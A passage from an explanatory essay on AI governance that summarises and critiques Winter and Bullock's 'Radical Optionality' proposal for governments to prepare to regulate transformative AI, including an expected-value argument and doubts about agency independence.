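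Enforcement would also be uneven. People in 46 European countries can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty containing the right to life, but with a declaration that Americans cannot rely on it directly in their own courts. China has signed that treaty without ratifying it. One counterargument is that the right to life binds every state as customary law, with or without a treaty. Even so, a successful case would most likely force a European government to tighten its rules, while most of the leading developers are in America and China. This could widen the regulatory gap between Europe and the United States beyond what their own politics would have produced.

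### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should put off the choice between precaution and permission and spend the time preparing for it. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will end up overseeing it because it will have military uses, and that building the institutions to do that well takes years.

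They argue against permissionless innovation using the examples of nuclear power and nuclear weapons. They think governments probably overregulated nuclear power, leading to many deaths from air pollution. But nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and they expect transformative AI to be closer to nuclear weapons in military importance. A government that had not prepared for this would then regulate in a panic.

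Their objections to strong precaution are that it would forbid every revolutionary technology, that research would continue in authoritarian states whatever democracies did, and that AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. They also doubt that legislators can write detailed rules in advance. Personal computers made a 1992 American law on home taping obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million.

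Their programme consists of measures that they think would hardly slow developers down:

- Developers would report safety results to the government and publish what isn't sensitive. Under Biden's rule, they estimate, this meant about five companies sending an email every few months.
- The law would protect employees who report dangers, even when the company has broken no law.
- Governments would test models, hire far more technical experts and help companies protect models from theft.
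- Regulatory agencies, not statutes, would define which models count, so that officials could update the definition quickly.
- Congress would not override state laws until it had decided what should replace them.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in how much it would have governments spend on preparation. They would set almost no limit, since even a small improvement in how the transition goes would repay the spending. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because they fear governments would misuse them, citing the Defense Department's attempt to punish Anthropic during a contract dispute.

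Two months after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic that was close to the hurried and clumsy intervention they had predicted from an unprepared government. They were less accurate about politics. They did not expect sweeping measures to have a realistic chance soon, but by September senators were negotiating a power to block releases.

The main weakness is that preparation helps only if there is time to use it. If the technology with a benefit of 100 and a possible loss of 10,000 has a 2% chance of catastrophe, allowing it without safeguards has an expected value of −100, so a ban is better. If a well-prepared government would spot and stop the danger three times out of four, the expected loss falls from 200 to 50, and allowing the technology is worth +50. If it would succeed only one time in four, the expected loss is 150 and a ban is better. The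 strategy beats a ban only if the government would stop the danger more than half the time. Winter and Bullock give reasons to think that preparation would raise the chance of success, but not that it would raise it above half. For a model whose weights are already public, or agents that act within hours, that chance could be very low.

There are also doubts about who would hold the new powers. A reader commenting on Bullock's own summary of the proposal pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that members of the Federal Trade Commission serve at the president's pleasure, which makes it harder to build an expert and independent agency. Bullock accepts that officials might misuse new authority and that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. A second reader thought this disagreement was the harder problem. Two governments with the same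 test results would still have to decide how much danger is too much, and the proposal includes no method for deciding.
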